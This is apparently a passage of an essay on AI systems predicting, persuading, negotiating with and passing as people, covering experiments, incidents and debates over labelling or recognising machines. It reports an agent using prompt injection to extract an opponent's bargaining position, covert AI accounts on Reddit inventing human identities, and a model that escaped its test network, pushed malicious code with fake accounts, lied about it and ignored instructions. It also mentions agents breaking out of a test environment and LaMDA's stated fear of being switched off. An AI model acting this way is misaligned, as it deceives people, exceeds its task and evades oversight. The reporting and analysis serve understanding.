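A model can also predict how many people in a group will do something without reliably predicting which ones will. Suppose 60 of a landlord's 100 tenants would accept a rent increase and 40 would leave. A model that labels 60 tenants at random as accepting gets the total right, but it is right about a given tenant only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for guessing that every tenant will accept. The landlord could use the total to set one rent for the whole building, but not to decide how hard to push a particular tenant.

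Simulations of populations can be accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a difference of about 0.06 between simulated and real answers on kinds of opinion survey included in the model's training, so about 6 per cent of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. Peng's twins did worse, even at the population level. Together, they estimated the average answer to each question roughly as well as a sample of about ten real people would have.

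If predictions and true values both follow bell curves, predictions with a correlation of 0.20 put a person in the correct half of the population about 56 per cent of the time. The seller in the pricing example expects 25 with no information and 31.25 if they always know which half the buyer is in. If they are right only 56 per cent of the time, they expect about 25.2, a gain they would hardly notice unless they had millions of customers.

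Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park's study, adding interviews and surveys shrank the gaps in accuracy by education and income to less than three percentage points. Neither study suggests that poorer people are the most exposed to this kind of prediction, though a firm with long records of their spending might find otherwise.

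### Persuasion with and without personal data

If predicting people helps to persuade them, an AI system should change more minds when it has information about the person it is talking to. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In short online debates, 900 people argued with either GPT-4 or another participant about questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

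When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, it raised the odds that they would agree more with their opponent by 81 per cent, compared with debates between two people who had no such data. This means that when GPT-4 with the data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Without the data, it raised the odds by 22 per cent, which could be due to chance. The same data did not measurably help human debaters.

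The paper's best-known result was that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that personal data raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a margin of error from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. The experiment was too small to tell a large benefit from none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly personalised the arguments.

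*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence from a much larger experiment. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. To personalise the conversations, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on such data together with nine facts about each person, including age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

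Changing the models' instructions had about five times as large an effect. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

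These results suggest that modelling the individual adds little to the persuasive effect of supplying many arguments. However, Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one way of knowing a person, giving the model a short profile in advance. Every chatbot in the study could also read and answer what the participant typed. Conversations changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and some of that difference may come from answering a person's particular objections. The profiles were also of the kind that barely improved the digital twins. A persuader with years of somebody's private messages might do better, but nobody has shown this in a trial as large.

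### Why the machine out-argued the champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. On political issues, AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and they could win up to £1,000.

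The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI's prompt, practise against it, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It then did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

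Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. In this experiment, at least, the AI was most persuasive when it behaved least like a person. A program built to win the imitation game would have to give up its main advantage as a persuader, because no human witness could produce 294 words in under a second.

Persuaders were more persuasive when they made more claims, whether or not the claims were true. The total number of claims predicted the persuasiveness of each type of persuader better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false (a correlation of 0.05).

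The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The average gift was 6.6 pence higher after talking to the canvassers than after a conversation about something else, and 21.3 pence higher after talking to the AI.

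Most of the effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The first ten minutes may be enough for a seller who needs one signature, but a campaign that wants to change how people vote next year would have to keep talking to them.

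### From Diplomacy to a market of agents

A bargainer, unlike a persuader, can try to get better terms without changing what people want. The best-known early machine to bargain with people was Cicero, which Meta built for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero used the position and the messages to predict what each player would do, planned its own moves accordingly, and wrote messages to suit the plan. In 2022 it played 40 games in an anonymous online league against people who did not know it was a machine. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Its score depended on both negotiation and tactics, so it doesn't show how much Cicero gained from negotiating.

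General-purpose language models can now negotiate without being designed for a particular game. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 entrants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

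Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals, and they earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue against another. But when they reached a deal, they got less from it than colder agents did, while agents with forceful instructions got more. People face the same trade-off between reaching more deals and getting more from each one.

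The agent that took the largest share used prompt injection, a method that would not work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for terms close to that position. A seller dealing with a human buyer, by contrast, has to infer the buyer's reservation value from behaviour. The other agents' ratings put the injecting agent in the bottom 4 per cent for satisfaction with the negotiation, which kept it from winning the overall prize. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and protected its notes from such attacks. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for the share it took.

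Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate against the agents in 1,550 negotiations. The people tended to like the same agents that other agents liked, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers were still collecting data and did not report whether people or agents got the better terms. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the formal models are mainly about that question.

### Agents of unequal strength

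The competition used only one model, so it could not show whether a better model wins better terms. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested that with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they would sell and buy, and then each employee's agent traded on an internal message board without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead.

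People with the stronger model completed about two more deals. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. One version of a seller's agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, and the other sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

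The people with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by the stronger model 4.05 on average and deals made by the weaker one 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed run, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker one's, a split that could easily happen by chance. When they answered, they could see the results of all four runs but had not been told which model produced which. Only one run, in which every agent was Opus, led to actual exchanges, so nobody lost money by having the smaller model.

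Stronger models also had an advantage outside the experiment with Anthropic's staff. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated haggling over consumer goods and found that larger models in the Qwen family won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. In the formal models, a large firm gains by knowing more about its customers than they know about it. These experiments suggest that it could also gain simply by paying for a better agent.

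An agent also needs to know what the person it represents wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. Each agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's ranking on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, rather than because they traded badly. The choice of model again affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

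If agents always divided the gains in the same proportion, an opponent could learn the pattern and exploit it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested whether they do by tripling the profit available to the two sides in simulated supply contracts. The buyer's share rose from 40 to 53 per cent, so the agents were not following a fixed rule for splitting the money.

People can use AI in negotiations without handing over control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an AI adviser, coach and delegate in a game where players trade coloured chips that they value differently. It examines how much of the delegate's advantage arises because people change the AI's proposals when they keep the final decision.

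An AI system can also work for both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people first negotiated an agreement by themselves, for a bonus of up to $3 depending on the result. An AI agent then privately asked each person what they wanted and proposed a deal meant to be better for both, which they could accept or reject. According to the paper's title, outcomes improved, much as partial information helped both sides in the pricing example. The benefit depends on the agent keeping what each side tells it secret from the other.

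### The price of an AI label

People may treat a machine differently when they know they are bargaining with one. To measure this, an experimenter has to keep the behaviour the same and change only the label. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, did this by using people for every role. They put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points, over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but did not know their own label. The table shows the results in groups with both labels.

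| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average payoff over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less. Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion, and it remained even when all three players joined the agreement. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled AI, who were also people, made a similar distinction. The gap did not shrink noticeably over the ten rounds, although everyone had time to learn that the "AI" players behaved like the others.

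Some groups were told that the AI players were independent agents, and others that each AI player acted for a human, who would presumably bear any loss. The gap was 16.0 pence a round when the AI players were described as independent and 14.8 pence when they acted for humans, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a modest effect of the description, but a person who sends an openly artificial agent to negotiate may well lose money by doing so.

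Godazgar and colleagues could not tell why players offered less. Some players may have expected a machine to accept worse terms, while others may have thought it had a weaker claim to a fair share. In the earlier research they reviewed, people were generally less generous towards AI partners, and describing the same behaviour as AI-generated sometimes reduced trust and cooperation. Several studies found smaller differences or none when the AI partner acted fairly or the players shared norms of cooperation.

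Disclosure seems to weaken persuasion less, perhaps because people find it easier to concede a point to a machine than to share money with one. Hackenburg's team cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, so its success did not depend on passing as human. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI system had 37 per cent higher odds of moving towards its view. This is only a correlation, and the quality of the arguments may have led them to that belief.

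If this difference holds up, firms have more reason to hide that a bargaining agent is an AI than to hide that a persuasive chatbot is one. The loss from the AI label was of roughly the same order as the gain from a stronger model in Project Deal, which was about an eighth of the average price. The two games were too different to compare directly, but a firm might find it cheaper to hide that its agent is an AI than to improve the agent.

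### What small stakes leave out

None of the experiments described here tested whether predicting a person's behavior helps someone profit from negotiating with them. Such a test would require building a twin of a particular person, using it to plan a negotiation with them, and comparing the result with that of a negotiation planned without it. Park and Peng measured only predictions, and the agents in Project Deal and Project Swap had information about their own side but no model of the other side.

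The sums were also small. Someone who doesn't mind losing 15 pence in a game might take advice, wait a week or refuse to deal with a machine when negotiating a salary. The persuasion experiments depended on volunteers who had agreed to talk, often for more than ten minutes, with a stranger whose messages they would normally be free to ignore. For these reasons, the machine's advantage is probably smaller outside the laboratory.

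In other respects, this evidence may understate what firms could gain. The twins relied on what people said about themselves, while a bank or a shop has years of records of what they did with their money at real prices. A firm can also test small changes on millions of customers and keep the ones that work. With that many customers, an average gain of 0.2 per sale would be worth having, though it is too small for any of these experiments to detect.

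Laboratory rules also put players in more equal positions than people often have outside the laboratory. In Godazgar's game, every player could make offers, had the same time limit and could lose only a bonus. In the formal models, the people who lost the most were a buyer who faced a single seller and a worker whose employer could do without them. An experimenter can copy that imbalance with points or a few pounds, but cannot put a participant's home or job at risk to see what they would accept.

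## Cases in which AI systems acted as people outside the laboratory

People have lost savings to machines that imitated their relatives, and an engineer lost his job after speaking up for a chatbot. The stakes in such cases are higher than in laboratory experiments, but they cannot be used to estimate how often machines pass as people, because they become known only when somebody confesses, complains or notices. If moderators expose 20 machine accounts on a forum, the forum may have had 25 or 2,000, and moderators will miss more of them as the machines get better at passing.

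### Undisclosed accounts on Change My View

Change My View is a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, even partly. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these arguments through AI accounts without telling the members. They described the experiment in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

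The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like successful members. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the instructions for the guessing model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

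| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta (%) |
|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18 |
| AI with the post only | 17 |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9 |
| Human members | 3 |

The AI accounts probably did argue better than most members, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers randomised only among their own three methods, so the comparison with people was not a randomised one. Every AI comment was the best of 16, while the human figure includes comments that members wrote quickly. The researchers also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because those posts were later deleted. In a fairer comparison, the method with personal details did better than about 99 per cent of members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. A delta shows only that someone was persuaded at the time, and in the controlled experiments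 most of the change in opinion had faded months later. The guessed personal details made almost no difference, as in the larger of those experiments.

The forum bans AI-generated comments, so the accounts had to pass as human to take part. No account admitted to being a machine, so it is unknown whether passing as human made their arguments more persuasive. The model trained to write like a successful member earned deltas about half as often as the others, which suggests that sounding like a member was not what persuaded people. But some comments depended on a false human identity. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers give weight to such testimony because they think the writer lived through it. The draft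 gives no separate success rate for comments with an invented life story.

The researchers reported that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit's chief lawyer, quoted in the Deccan Herald, said the company had detected many of the accounts. Both statements may be true, because Reddit can look for technical signs that users cannot see. Some users may also have been suspicious without saying so.

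The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers said that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, gave up both publication and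 any further use of the data.

For four months, a few researchers influenced the forum without its members' knowledge or consent. The members got some control back through publicity and Reddit's lawyers, but neither would do much against an anonymous group abroad. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, points out that volunteers still do the work of keeping such forums human. The deception also harms honest members. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people will now trust that they are not arguing with bots. A real survivor of abuse who describes her experience there may meet more doubt than before.

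### Fake accounts in a software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether AI models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, went beyond the simulated network and submitted malicious code to a real software project that anyone can contribute to. It then created fake accounts for several invented people and used them to urge the project's maintainer, who decides which code to accept, to approve the change.

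A member of the public spotted the malicious code. The model then claimed to have included it by accident and posted further endorsements meant to look independent, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The maintainer refused the change. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but its *Incident Report* of August 2026 acknowledged that some attempts had come close to succeeding and that people's vigilance had stopped them. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules.

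The fake accounts were useful to the model mainly because they seemed to belong to several people. A maintainer who hears the same opinion from three strangers has some reason to take it more seriously than if only one had given it. If the maintainer had known that a single AI system controlled all the accounts, their support would have counted for nothing, even if the maintainer was willing to accept code from machines. Passing as human did not help in the end because other people could read the code. Someone judging a product review or a letter to a politician usually has nothing comparable to inspect.

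The model also often misjudged whether the maintainer was a person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October report on the incident, found that the model's written reasoning frequently described the maintainer as a simulated part of the test. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

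Better information should correct an honest mistake of this kind, so Järviniemi and colleagues reran the situation in simulation. They added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it went on attacking in every trial, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials. They think the model was engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on.

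This case is the best documented of the five, with full transcripts and separate investigations by AISI and the model's developer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In 100 new simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues generated, the same model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of trials, while Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models were also more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, so their restraint might not carry over to real work. AISI counted every run, which is rare for cases from ordinary use, but its figures cover only these models, on tasks of this kind, with their filters off, so they give no general rate of such behaviour.

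### Impersonation fraud

In fraud, a person usually decides on the deception and uses AI to carry it out. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes "family in distress" calls, in which a criminal uses a copy of a relative's voice to ask for money. Imitating a particular person to somebody who knows them well was hard in the experiments, but the victim of such a call is much worse placed than an interrogator, because they are frightened, in a hurry and have not been warned that one of two voices is fake. Victims who hang up and ring the relative's own number can compare the caller with the real person, much as the interrogator in Turing's game compares a machine with a human.

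The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, whose report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that mention AI. The totals in the first two rows are from PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the averages are calculated from them.

| | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion |
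| Average loss | about $39,900 | about $20,700 |

AI therefore appears in about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. The higher average loss per AI complaint does not show that AI makes fraud more profitable, because $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and such scams tend to be expensive with or without AI. Many of them used AI for something other than impersonating someone the victim knew. A closer example of such impersonation is email fraud in which criminals pose as a company's managers or suppliers. AI-written emails and cloned voices accounted for just over $30 million, or about 1 per cent, of the $3 billion that businesses lost this way.

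The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report a cloned voice only if they realise it was cloned, so the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be counted. iTnews takes the small AI share of investment losses as a sign that most victims failed to recognise the technology, but many of those scams may not have used any. The count may also include scams that did not use AI, since a victim may find it easier to believe that a machine copied their grandson's voice than that a stranger imitated it over a bad line.

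Criminals impersonated people before they had AI. The FBI centre, IC3, recorded $797.9 million in losses to people who pretended to be government officials in 2025, a figure that includes fraud committed with and without AI. AI lowers the cost of each attempt and lets one criminal approach many more people, in more languages and voices. The fraud depends entirely on deception, since nobody would send bail money if they knew the caller was a program. Because voices can be cloned, honest callers may now also have to prove who they are, such as a daughter who really has been arrested and needs her parents' help.

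### An advocate for LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, knew from the start that he was talking to a machine. His work included testing whether LaMDA, an experimental language model for conversation, would produce discriminatory or hateful language. In June 2022 he told The Washington Post that he believed LaMDA was sentient. He published a long conversation in which its replies described a fear of being switched off and a wish to be recognized as a person. He wanted Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He told Wired that he had invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA because it had asked for one.

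Google replied that its staff had reviewed his claims and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

The published conversation is weak evidence about LaMDA. Lemoine and a colleague put it together from several sessions and edited their own questions for readability. Early on, Lemoine told the program that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. A model trained to produce plausible replies would tend to agree. When Nitasha Tiku, the Post's reporter, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like one, so it had acted like the robot she wanted. His explanation fits the view that LaMDA had no settled opinion about itself at least as well as his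 own view that it was sentient.

Lemoine's behavior is much better documented, because he described his actions in public and Google confirmed the dispute. LaMDA did not need to pass as human for him to grant it a little standing. He knew it was a machine, and he still argued for it and risked his career. Weizenbaum's secretary had wanted privacy with ELIZA while knowing it was a program, but Lemoine went further and made demands of Google on LaMDA's behalf.

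This standing gave LaMDA no power over Google. The company kept control of the program and the records of its conversations, and still decided what to do with it, while Lemoine lost his job. Google also had good reason to reject his claim, because he was making demands of the company. A company that sells companionship might welcome customers who feel as he did, because they would be reluctant to cancel their subscriptions. One engineer's reaction does not show how many people would respond this way. Thousands of people may have talked to similar programs without feeling as he did, and the press would have had no reason to report it.

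### Agents that act for their users

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which came into use in late 2026, send messages and buy things for their users. Because they act for a real person, they can pass as human without inventing a person. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can send email and make purchases through any account the user connects. A plumber who gets an email from a customer's own address will naturally assume that the customer wrote it. The customer exists and wants the tap repaired, but the plumber may be haggling with a program, which doesn't get tired or embarrassed as a person might.

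In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused the company of disguising the agent's visits as those of a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that an agent following a user's instructions should have the same permissions as the user, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep shoppers in front of its advertisements. The companies disagreed about who decides how a customer may shop, not about whether a real customer wanted the goods. If Amazon can recognise agents, it can block them or show them different offers, while an agent that passes as a person gets the same access and offers as a person.

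When an AI agent acts for a customer, passing as a person may protect the weaker party. In the group bargaining experiment, players labelled as AI earned less even when the other players were told that those players acted for a human. A customer whose agent says it is an AI might similarly get worse terms from a shop or a landlord. The other side also has a reasonable interest in knowing that it is dealing with an AI, because an agent can send the same enquiry to 50 plumbers with almost no effort from its user, and each plumber has to spend time replying.

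Other effects do not depend on an AI system being mistaken for a person. An agent that compares every shop saves its user money whether or not the shops know what it is. A user with a weaker agent may get worse deals without noticing, as happened in the market Anthropic ran among its employees. Worse deals are harder to detect in ordinary use than in that market, because a buyer sees one price and cannot know what another agent would have paid. The company that runs the agents can see far more. If a landlord and a tenant use the same service to agree a rent, the company may know both the most the tenant would pay and the least the landlord would accept.

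## What status should machines that pass as people have? Arguments, opinion and law

The law could require an AI agent that haggles with a plumber to identify itself, let it pass as its user, or let it sign the contract in its own name. Some writers want to ban or label machines that seem human, while others want people to treat such machines more as they treat one another. Others would let AI systems own property and make contracts whether or not they resemble people. Still others think resemblance to people is the wrong standard for deciding a machine's status.

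### Forbid or label

In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for real people online, in an essay that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. Dennett compared making these systems to forging money, which societies have punished severely because it undermines trust. He wanted to punish anyone who makes counterfeit people or passes them along. He also proposed hidden marks in AI output that phones and computers would detect, like the pattern that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes. Anyone who removed the marks would face "horrific penalties", and AI companies would be liable for any misuse of their products.

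Dennett expected enormous damage to trust even if people learned to recognise the fakes. The undisclosed accounts on Change My View cast doubt on honest members, which supports his view. He also feared that voters would either be manipulated by counterfeit people or stop paying attention to anything, and that either outcome would suit whoever controlled the machines.

Dennett had spent decades arguing that we understand people, animals and some machines by taking an "intentional stance", predicting what they will do by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. Some readers of Daily Nous thought this left him no grounds for calling a machine counterfeit if treating it as real was useful. Others answered that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. They seem to be right, because a ban on posing as human could apply even to a machine with real beliefs, just as people,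 who have real beliefs, are banned from posing as police officers.

In *Counterfeit digital persons*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) took the danger seriously but found the comparison with money weak. He argued that forged coins mainly hurt the ruler, who collected taxes and paid salaries in the same currency, and that they helped people trade when real coins were scarce. He also worried that fear of deception would lead governments to build a surveillance society that would be hard to undo. But the comparison fits fraud better than he allows. A parent who sends bail money to a cloned voice bears the loss personally, like a shopkeeper who accepts a forged note.

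In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed labelling, a milder remedy than a ban. His law would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the systems to identify themselves at the start of every interaction, even with other machines. Walsh wants a bot sent to buy a car, for example, to be able to distinguish a salesperson from the dealer's bot.

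The name refers to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Parliament withdrew the rule in 1896. Walsh concedes that it restricted cars more than safety required and that the railways profited from it. He still thinks people deserve a warning while a technology is new, and he would accept repealing his own law once AI systems are common. He also admits some deceptions may be useful, as in interactive fiction or, more controversially, robots that keep elderly people company. He is unsure about text, because readers may not care whether a program wrote a table of share prices but may want to know whether one wrote a match report.

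Walsh does not consider how the label might harm the person the machine represents, who may get worse terms, as players labelled AI did in the group bargaining experiment. Lawmakers drafting a labelling law would have to weigh that harm against the other side's interest in knowing. They might also forbid landlords, for example, from offering worse terms because of the label, which Walsh's proposal does not do.

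Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants more than a label, because people can know that they are talking to a program and still believe that it suffers, as Blake Lemoine did with LaMDA. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) predicted that developers would soon be able to build "seemingly conscious AI" by combining fluent language and a warm personality with long memory, claims about experiences, apparent desires, and the freedom to set and pursue goals. This would not show that the system was conscious, but some people would campaign for its rights, and others would struggle to refute them because nobody can observe another's consciousness directly. He wants developers to leave out signs of consciousness where they can, and to build in moments that break the illusion.

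In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) criticised Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. He called this circular, because the model repeats the uncertainty the company taught it and people take the reply as a sign of an inner life. He also argued that a capable system would be harder to control if it had learned that it might have rights. He cited an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise their score on a benchmark, broke out of their test environment and hacked other systems. He asked readers to imagine that such agents also believed they were unfairly imprisoned.

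If the charge of circularity rules out Claude's trained expressions of uncertainty as evidence of consciousness, it would also rule out a trained denial as evidence against it. Suleyman says flatly that AI systems are not conscious but grants that the science is unsettled. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman said in November he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* notes that Microsoft competes with Anthropic, which gives him a commercial motive but doesn't make him wrong.

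His argument about control is a prediction about how machines will behave, and it does not depend on whether they are conscious. Researchers could test it by training one model to deny that it has any moral status and an otherwise identical model to express uncertainty, then comparing how the two respond to being shut down.

### Recognise

The philosopher Daniel Estrada takes nearly the opposite view in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018). He starts from Turing's 1947 plea for "fair play", which he reads as a warning against double standards. We usually accept without cross-examination that a person who can hold a conversation is intelligent. On Estrada's reading, a machine deserves the same treatment, and the hostile questioning typical of Turing tests is unfair because an intelligent person might do badly under it too.

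Estrada applies the principle to delivery robots, which nobody mistakes for people. San Francisco restricted them on its pavements in 2017, and passers-by sometimes bully robots. He argues that a robot could have a right to use the pavement without being a person or nearly as clever as one. He also thinks people must be willing to change their behaviour and deal with machines in public, because machines can learn human standards only through contact with people. Most AI safety research, by contrast, tries to change only the machine.

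Estrada accepts that different standards can sometimes be reasonable, since we may want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. In his example, a delivery robot's right to use the pavement would for now belong in practice to the delivery company, and pedestrians would have to give up the space. Ordinary property law already protects the robot from vandals.

People recognise each other as people, but in a Turing test only the interrogator judges. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) therefore requires a machine to recognise intelligent conversation as well as produce it. A fully reciprocal test would have no separate interrogators. Each participant, human or machine, would talk to every other participant twice, for five minutes each time, and then say which of the others were people. With six participants, this would take two and a half hours if only one pair talked at a time.

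The argument for such a test is that recognising other minds is part of having a mind like ours. When a website's automatic check classifies you as a robot, you conclude that the check is stupid rather than doubt that you are human. Judging well is not enough, though, because even a check that never made a mistake would only be a filter.

Machines might do badly as judges, since chatbots have proved poor at recognising other AI systems. But many people would fail too, as the Finnish judges did with ChatGPT, and nobody would withdraw their rights because of it. People don't have to earn their status by passing tests, so it is odd to require this of machines.

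Critics of recognition object that imitating people is not enough to earn it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, produced messages asking the journalist Kevin Roose to stop his questions and respect its boundaries. From a person, those requests would give Roose a reason to stop. Supporters of recognition can say that anyone who ignores such requests should have a good reason. Critics can answer that a system trained on human writing will produce them whether or not it has any boundaries. On this view, such requests matter between people because both sides live with the consequences of what they say. They can hurt each other, hold each other to promises and remember being let down.

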